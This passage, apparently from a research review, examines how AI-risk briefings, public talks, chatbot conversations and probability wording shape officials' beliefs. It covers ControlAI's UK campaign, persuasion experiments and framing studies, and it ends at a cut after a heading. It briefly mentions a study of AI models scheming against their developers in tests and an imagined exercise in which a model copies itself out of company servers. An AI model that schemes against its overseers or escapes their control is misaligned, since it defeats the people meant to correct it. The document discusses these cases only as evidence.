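Officials seldom have time to look for specialists, so the speaker is often whoever asked for the meeting, and that person usually wants something. Nobody can cover the evidence on AI risk in under an hour, so the speaker has to choose what to leave out. A short meeting also limits how many questions the official can ask. The official will hear the opposing case only if the speaker presents it fairly or someone invites a person who believes it. A speaker who will end by requesting something, such as a vote or a signature, has a reason to prefer a strong impression to an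 accurate one. Nobody can tell how the meeting changed the official's beliefs unless someone asks the official for probabilities before and after it.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, has described its method in detail. The group began with no contacts in Parliament, so it emailed parliamentarians, followed up persistently and offered a 45-minute briefing, usually with two of its staff.

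García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends that the briefer start by appealing to other people's authority. The briefer shows the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the names of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who signed it. The briefer then explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line and understand little of how they work, using as an example a paper on models that schemed against their developers in tests. Next, the briefer asks why AI shouldn't have to pass safety checks before the public uses it, as bridges, medicines and aircraft do. Finally, the briefer invites the parliamentarian to support a campaign statement publicly.

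Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The case for short briefings is that the main obstacle is lack of attention. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first seventy or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional chatbot use. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituency work, so nobody in the office can read technical papers. Research therefore rarely reaches MPs unless someone goes and explains it to them. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*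 that awareness spreads by itself once enough colleagues have taken a public position. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After forty or fifty, supporters began introducing ControlAI to other parliamentarians.

ControlAI's supporters can also argue that its briefings correct an existing imbalance. Several parliamentarians said that technology companies often lobby them about the benefits of AI. In an assessment of ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. But ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, who do not have to disclose their meetings, so it is unknown how much they hear from industry compared with others.

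By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed supported the statement. According to lgonza, it had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it when they met ControlAI had signed. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Both assessors disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

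### What the signatures can show

García Martínez regards a public position as "a tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. It is better evidence than polite thanks after a meeting. MPs and staffers had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some people did.

However, parliamentarians can sign the statement without estimating the probability of extinction. The statement begins by reporting that eminent people have called extinction risk from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the size of the risk. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 50%, or one whose main worry is deepfakes,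 which García Martínez says have led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law is adequate. The signatures therefore do not show how far a briefing moved anyone's estimate, or whether it moved in the right direction.

The conversion rate doesn't measure how many parliamentarians the briefings persuaded, either. Those who accept an invitation from a group they have never heard of are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email. AI also became more prominent in the news during the campaign, and constituents were writing to their MPs about it, so some of those who signed might have come to support the statement without a briefing. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by inviting parliamentarians in random order and comparing those it had briefed with those still waiting, much as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian mayors.

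The briefings are also one-sided. Both briefers normally work for ControlAI, and García Martínez's advice on objections is mainly about overcoming them. For example, if a parliamentarian thinks a company's board would stop a dangerous project, the advice is to ask whether boards always prevent harm. That is a fair reply, but a specialist who thinks the risk is small might give the parliamentarian a better objection.

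García Martínez also tells briefers never to change their message to suit a party, to admit when a subject is outside their expertise and to be open about how certain they are. This is good advice for helping listeners become well calibrated. But in the same post, García Martínez treats it as settled that superintelligence cannot be developed safely, which is disputed.

Even a scrupulously honest speaker can mislead through the choice of examples. Suppose that researchers have run twenty independent safety tests on AI systems. If AI is hard to control, each test has a 60% chance of an alarming result, and if it is easy to control, the chance is 30%. An official who starts by giving a 10% chance to "hard to control" then hears about three alarming results. What the official should now believe depends on how the speaker chose them:

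| How the speaker chose | What the official learns | Strength of the evidence | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three tests at random | All three were alarming | (0.6/0.3)³ = 8 to 1 | 47% |
| Searched all twenty for three alarming results | At least three of the twenty were alarming | 1.00/0.96 = 1.04 to 1 | 10.3% |

Three alarming results that a speaker found by searching through twenty tests are almost worthless as evidence, because twenty tests would very probably include three such results even if AI were easy to control. Three reassuring results that an industry lobbyist found the same way would be no more informative. An official who hears about a striking test should therefore ask how many other tests there were and how the speaker chose this one.

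### Advocates and staffers with the same information

Legislators may already discount what advocates tell them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this with 81 legislators and sixteen bills on veterans' affairs in the lower house of a southern US state. They randomly assigned some legislators to a face-to-face briefing from a veterans' advocate and others to one from a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus. Both gave the same information about four randomly chosen bills. The advocate, a disabled veteran, knew many of the legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

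Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5% of those the advocate covered and 26.7% of those the staffer covered. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked only when it came from the staffer. The raw figures overstate the evidence for this, because two popular bills happened to come up more often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for the mix of bills, they estimated the staffer's effect at 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate's at −1.2 (standard error 2.1). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Three further experiments, in which lobbyists sent information to legislators in a northern state, mostly by email, found no effect on whether the legislators tweeted their support.

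An earlier trial in the southern legislature makes the staffer's effect more believable. In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said he had briefed about 75 legislators while working as an unpaid intern for a caucus, so he appears to have been the staffer in the later trial too. Each legislator got a one-page report on each of four bills and about fifteen minutes of discussion. The briefings produced roughly one extra cosponsorship for every twenty legislators briefed on a bill. As in Brazil, briefings also affected people who did not attend them, at least on uncontroversial bills. When Zelizer combined the two trials, he found that briefing one legislator affected their officemate about 60% as much.

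These experiments measured public support, as ControlAI did, so they do not show whose beliefs became more accurate. Distrusting advocates protects a legislator from selective evidence, but it also leads the legislator to discount advocates who are right. This tradeoff is hard to avoid on AI risk because many of the people who know the subject well work for companies that sell AI or for groups that want to restrict it.

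### A public talk at Harvard

People at one event were asked for probabilities before and after it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of the physics department then talked with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might understand human goals better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

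*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after a public event. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

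The mean risk estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by only one range, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

Newcomers moved most. This table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before:

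| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences between them emerged during the event. The fall in the experts' estimates came from only two people out of ten, so little can be concluded from it. Perhaps the experts had already heard everything Soares said and had little reason to change their estimates.

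Confidence also rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.80 points. Across the whole audience, people whose risk estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and felt greater clarity. But the same pattern would have appeared if a good speaker had persuaded them of something false.

The event could not show whether people had become more accurate, mainly because nobody knows the true probability. The new average is closer to the truth than the old one only if the true probability is above 53.7%, the midpoint between the two averages. The audience would have become more accurate if the true probability were 90%, but less accurate and more confident if it were 5%.

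There was also no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. A second audience, randomly assigned to hear a sceptic for the same length of time, would have helped. If each audience had moved equally far towards its own speaker's view, that would have suggested that the shift depended more on the choice of speaker than on the facts about AI.

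The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Officials required to attend such a talk might react quite differently, and the half of the audience who did not complete both surveys may have too.

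Researchers can test for bias without knowing the true risk. Anyone who can predict that a talk will raise their estimate should raise it before the talk. If people allow properly for a speaker's known position, their average change over many talks should be close to zero. The Harvard event cannot show whether its audience was biased, because all 89 people heard the same arguments, which may have been stronger than they expected. A series of talks by speakers on both sides could provide a test. If newcomers kept moving towards each speaker's position, they would be giving the speakers too much weight.

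### Stories, demonstrations and exercises

Informing officials requires getting their attention first, and accurate information may be no better at this than a good story. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, all of which included an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others provided expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Half of the messages focused on economic and geopolitical competition and half on ethical and social effects.

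In the experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the control messages. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. Whether the theme was economic or ethical made no difference. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which fits ControlAI's view that many politicians would welcome help with an unfamiliar subject.

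Engagement here meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. Nobody asked the legislators what they believed about AI, so the experiment does not show that stories inform people as well as expert information does. The two could easily differ in how well they inform. One wrongful arrest proves that such errors happen, but to judge how common they are, a legislator also needs to know how many searches the police ran. A single memorable case is usually weak evidence, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence.

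Live demonstrations have a similar strength and weakness. García Martínez finds that many parliamentarians have seen only unimpressive uses of AI, and jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. ControlAI recommends a video of under two minutes for the paper on scheming. Such a demonstration can quickly correct a factual mistake. An official who was 90% sure that no AI system could deceive its developers would have good reason to change their mind after seeing one do it.

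A demonstration can show that a system is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs or whether it would occur outside the test. To judge either, an official would need to know how many attempts the presenters made and what instructions the system had. Officials already pay too little attention to confidence intervals in studies, and a demonstration does not come with one. Presenters could help by asking officials to predict the system's result on each of a dozen tasks, including some that it fails, before seeing it. This would give each official a calibration score, though one based on few predictions.

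In a tabletop exercise, officials play out their response to an imagined crisis. An exercise on AI might begin with a model that has copied itself out of a company's computers, and the organisers then add complications as the group makes decisions. This can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act, which is useful to know even if the crisis is very unlikely. The exercise is not evidence that the crisis is likely, because the organisers made up the scenario.

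A scenario exercise may make a crisis seem more likely, because participants spend hours imagining how it could happen. Friedman suspects that this kind of imagining causes officials' bias towards false positives. Organisers could check by asking participants for the probability of the crisis before and after the exercise, and giving a randomly chosen half of them a scenario in which the safeguards work. If the two halves' estimates then differ, the scripts have influenced them, since neither script contained evidence about the real world.

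### What chatbots reveal about persuasion

Chatbots make it much easier to study how conversation changes people's minds, because researchers can run thousands of conversations and check every claim in them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In its main studies, members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

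Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage seemed to come from how much information the AI systems could deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to a debater's message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching.

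Across thirteen groups of conversations, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to feeling that they had learned a lot.

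This makes officials' opinions of a briefing an unreliable measure of what they learned. The parliamentarians ControlAI briefed often said they had learned a great deal, and perhaps they had, but people in these conversations felt the same way after hearing false claims. Asking officials a few factual questions a week later would be a better check. Speakers might also make fewer claims and leave time for officials to question each one.

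*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The systems could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. People rated the system as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the system to use only accurate information made it far less able to promote a conspiracy.

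The effect of a conversation also depends on how someone comes to be in it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary life a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument. But an official who accepts a briefing has agreed to sit through one, so the larger figure is more relevant to briefings.

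Most of a briefing's effect may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Brazilian officials remembered a presenter's figure for longer, but that was a single number in a printed brief. If the effects of briefings on AI risk fade in the same way, a parliamentarian could still be publicly committed to a position long after the estimate behind it had moved back toward its earlier level. None of the chatbot experiments involved officials or asked about the probability of a catastrophe, so this is a guess.

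Telling people that the other side is trying to persuade them seems to help them resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this warning with a chatbot and found that it reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 UK policy issues. The researchers had picked issues on which chatbots were known to be persuasive. The warning would presumably weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, so it makes people more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

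Officials can already use chatbots as briefers, which has some advantages over a visiting speaker. They can ask for the strongest case on each side, question any claim for as long as they like, and tell the chatbot to include only what it can support. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that this last instruction is worth giving, but it will help less with estimates of catastrophic AI risk than with conspiracy theories, because a chatbot can get every fact right and still have no reliable way to turn those facts into a probability.

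## Stating an unlikely catastrophe in words, numbers and frames

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% might tell an official that it is "very unlikely", "3%" or "about 1 in 33", and the official could form a different belief from each. Researchers can measure any misunderstanding even when nobody knows the true risk, by comparing what the official understood with what the expert meant.

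### What "unlikely" means

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists often choose their words for probability from an official list. The US Director of National Intelligence issued one in 2015, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has another. The table compares the two lists with the average numbers people attach to the words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) takes these averages from an earlier review of studies. The IPCC's wording differs slightly in the first, fourth and last rows, and the average in the first row is for "almost never".

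| Word | US intelligence | IPCC | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | 0–1% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 16% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 69% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99–100% | 86% |

A US analyst can correctly describe a one-in-three risk as "unlikely", and a typical reader will think the risk is about half that size. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) notes in its summary of the research that such averages hide a lot of variation between readers.

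Both lists are least useful for very small risks. The American one stops at 1%, and the IPCC's has a single term for everything below that. A risk of 0.9% is 9,000 times as large as one in a million, but an author following the IPCC's list would call both "exceptionally unlikely".

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they would overestimate the risk of an unlikely catastrophe. Their readings moved closer to the official meaning when each term was printed with its numerical range. But readers given a range of 0–1% still have to guess where in it the risk lies.

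A single number avoids that problem, if forecasters know enough to justify one. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into coarse categories made them less accurate. So the forecasters were making finer distinctions than a short list of words can express. But forecasting records on ordinary political events, including this one, don't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe from a 0.3% one.

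### How national security officials respond to numbers

Some agencies avoid numbers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages, and its list of approved expressions has 34 terms. The usual argument is that a percentage makes a guess look scientific, so the decision maker trusts it too much and acts too soon.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel. Each official read about at least one proposed operation, with its probabilities given either in words or as percentages. One was a special forces mission to rescue three American aid workers held by the Islamic State. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance of this. The officials rated their support for going ahead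 and their support for waiting for more information, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

Among the 199 officials who read only this rescue scenario, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. The other 208 officials read three scenarios each. With percentages they were more willing to wait, but their support for acting was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. Officials given percentages were slightly more confident in their decisions, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that numbers make officials rush.

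Precision itself may not have made the officials cautious, because the two versions may not have conveyed the same risks. Friedman and colleagues translated "likely" as 65% and "very likely" as 80%, which gave the rescue a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of success. On an average reading of the words, the chance would have been 0.69 × 0.85 = 59%. The mismatch was larger for the chance of harming civilians, which was 35% in one version and "unlikely" in the other, a word that people read on average as 16%. Officials who saw percentages may have been less supportive of the raid because it looked less likely to succeed and more likely to harm civilians.

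Even if numbers make officials more cautious, the effect on AI policy would depend on the proposal they were considering. A cautious official might delay approving a powerful model until it had been tested more, but might also delay restricting one until there was more evidence of danger.

A percentage also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in that assessment. If an engineer estimates a 5% chance that a part will fail after testing thousands of them, and an AI researcher estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe after reading a dozen arguments, an official should expect the second figure to change far more as evidence arrives, but will know this only if the adviser says so.

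The 208 officials also made their own estimates, answering 35 questions about world affairs, again in either words or percentages. Those using percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average, because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to 6% or 8%, and there was no clear gap among the more accurate half of the officials. Friedman and colleagues suggest that people give less extreme answers when they choose from a list of words. Someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt may choose "very likely", which can mean 80%, but would write 95% if asked for a number. However, officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were similarly overconfident whether they used words or numbers.

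### Percentages, odds and the scale on offer

How researchers ask about a very small probability can change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

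The first figure is 750,000 times the second, whereas the medians for the tournament's experts (6%) and superforecasters (1%) differ only sixfold. The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it can't show which had more effect. Both could matter, because a box marked "%" encourages whole-number answers, the smallest of which above zero is 1, and examples of very rare events suggest that the answer should be tiny.

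People with settled views are probably harder to move in this way. Many of the experts had thought about extinction before, and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an official hearing about the subject for the first time is more like the college graduates, and one who answers "2%" on a form may mean little more than "small".

A list of ranges can have a similar effect. The Harvard audience who heard Nate Soares could choose no answer lower than "under 5%". Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. The options may also have suggested to undecided people that a middle answer was normal. A scale for very small risks could instead increase by factors of ten, from one in a million to one in ten, although any list of options gives some hint about what is normal.

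People also pay too little attention to the second number in a ratio. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that students rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, though the second disease is almost twice as deadly. An official comparing "1 in 200" with "3 in 1,000" could likewise think the second risk is larger. Giving both with the same denominator, as 5 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000, makes the comparison easy.

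Expected deaths are another way to frame a probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths. That figure is useful for comparing policies, but it can sound like a forecast that 80 million people will die, when the estimate implies a 99% chance that nobody dies this way.

### Threshold, horizon and scenario

A briefer can also change an official's impression by choosing which question to answer. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives two sets of medians from the 2022 tournament. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. A briefer can accurately quote the experts' 12% to alarm an official or the superforecasters' 0.4%, a figure thirty times smaller, to reassure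 them.

These are answers to different questions, so an official who gives them different weight is not showing a framing effect. But the official can be misled by remembering "12%" and forgetting which threshold it refers to. Reporting both groups' estimates for both thresholds takes one more sentence and makes that mistake less likely.

The time horizon has a purer framing effect, because the same belief can produce very different numbers. If the risk is 5% over the next 75 years and the same every year, it is about 0.07% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,500, and about 0.3% over a five-year parliament. A minister might ignore the annual figure but worry about the 75-year one. The risk from AI may also rise as systems become more capable, or fall as safeguards improve, so an adviser who divides a long-run estimate evenly across the years is adding an assumption that the original forecasters may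 not share.

Risk estimates based on a scenario mislead listeners who forget that the scenario may not happen. The Harvard question assumed that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Suppose an official puts the risk at 50% on that assumption and at 5% if governments step in, and sees a 30% chance that governments will leave companies alone. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%. Someone who reports the official's view as "a 50% chance of disaster" overstates the official's overall estimate almost threefold.

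### Framing experiments on elected politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested whether members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel notice when someone has framed a choice to influence them. Politicians might be expected to notice, because they work with slogans and statistics every day. The study used a well-known problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) describes in its report on an early version of the study.

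A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the government can choose between two programmes. In the version about gains, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the version about losses, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. The numbers are the same in both versions, but people tend to gamble more when they read about deaths. This table, from the study's supporting materials, shows how many chose the gamble:

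| Group | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 MPs | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The politicians did no better than the citizens. Their framing effect was slightly larger, but with so few MPs the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect was much smaller among the 29 Israeli MPs, at 16 points, but that sample is too small to show a real difference. Telling MPs they would have to answer for the decision in public made no clear difference.

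Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, ran a modified version of the experiment with 440 local politicians in the United States. The wording again changed their choices. This time, a reminder of public accountability made politicians more willing to gamble, but only if they meant to stand for re-election. Neither experiment provides evidence that accountability protects against framing.

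Politicians appeared to do worse than citizens on some of the other tasks. MPs were more attached to whichever policy was presented as the status quo. They were also more willing to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had fallen short, with 84% in favour compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues regard this as a stronger tendency to keep spending because of money already lost. But 86% of MPs supported the extra spending when the programme had lost $50 million and 81% when it had lost $200 million, so a larger loss did not make them more committed. They may have been more willing than citizens to fund government programmes in general.

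Experiments on the public may not show how politicians would respond. Joshua Kertzer compared political elites and the public across 162 experimental treatments and found a significant difference in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the pattern but noticed that most of the treatments had little effect on either group, which would make the groups look alike. Among the 30 treatments that clearly affected the elites, 19 affected the public differently, though selecting treatments by their effect on one group tends to exaggerate the gap. Differences were rarer for well-known psychological biases, such as framing, than for other treatments, so the comparison between MPs and citizens is probably safer than most.

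The politicians in these experiments were given the probabilities, and only their choices were measured. The results show that an official could give the same estimate after two differently worded briefings and still support different policies, but not that the wording changes what politicians believe about a risk. Officials might respond differently to a safety rule that "keeps a 97% chance of avoiding disaster" than to one that "leaves a 3% chance of disaster". Discussion with colleagues might weaken the effect, but the experiments did not test this because the politicians answered alone.

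### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The most prominent official summary of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, relies mainly on words. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first edition, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. It covers the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The first edition gives no probability for this, but says that experts disagree greatly about how likely it is in the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

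This description represents the dispute fairly, whereas an average would have hidden the experts' disagreement about whether the danger is real at all. But it is still hard for a minister to use, because it doesn't say how many experts are in each of the three groups. A minister could imagine three equal groups, or one large group and two small ones. The words are also vague where precision matters most. An average reader takes "likely" to mean about 69%, but "implausible" is not on either official list and could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million, and "modest" could mean almost anything between "likely" and "implausible".

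If the report had used numbers, its contributors might not have agreed on a threshold or on whose estimates to include. But the report could keep its three groups and add the range of probabilities that people in each group give. That would show the minister how far apart the experts are without suggesting that anyone has measured the risk.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers sometimes omit uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether this fear is justified. In the first, everyone read a figure, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the UK. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

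Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty and 4.31 with the range, which was not a significant difference. The vague sentence reduced it to 3.51. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, they found that the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. The pattern was similar for migration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, whatever people thought of immigration.

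Later results are broadly similar. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in twelve countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A range around the share of older patients who needed hospital care slightly reduced trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced both kinds of trust more. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Ranges had no significant effect on trust, whether the figures were current or forecast. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid study in which a range around predicted deaths lowered trust in scientists.

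Ranges may preserve trust partly because people don't absorb them. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width didn't significantly change how uncertain they thought the number was. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range thought the figure no more uncertain than people who saw none. An adviser who prints a range is being honest and may lose little trust, but may not make the reader any less sure. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, so officials may be no better at this. An adviser could explain what a range means for the decision, for instance that the low end would justify monitoring and the high end would justify a ban.

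Estimates of AI risk would test people's trust much harder. The highest number of deaths in the Covid forecast was about three times the lowest, whereas an honest range for AI catastrophe might run from 0.01% to 10%, a factor of a thousand. This range would also reflect disagreement among experts rather than a survey's margin of error. An official who saw it might admire the adviser's candour or decide that the experts know nothing, and none of these experiments used a range wide enough to show which is more likely.

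## What group discussion does to accuracy and confidence

The politicians in the framing experiments answered alone, but policymakers usually decide after talking to colleagues. Expert panels, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies also rely on conversation. Talking can correct people's errors or spread them. A fair test compares the group's accuracy after discussion with the accuracy of the average answer the same people would have given without talking.

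### Averaging without talking

Suppose each member of a panel estimates what percentage of companies will use a certain AI system next year, and a typical error is 10 points. Some members guess too high and others too low, so part of the error disappears in the average. How much disappears depends on the number of people, *n*, and on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If *σ* is the typical error of one person (strictly, the standard deviation), then:

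Typical error of the average = *σ* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*]

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

A thousand people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 do no better than five people with independent errors. A panel of 25 AI researchers who have mostly read the same papers would therefore gain little from adding another hundred. It might gain more from adding a few people who have learned different things.

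Discussion tends to make people's errors more correlated, because their estimates move towards one another. The errors then cancel less when the estimates are averaged, so discussion is worthwhile only if it improves the individual estimates enough to make up for this.

### One minute of debate in groups of five

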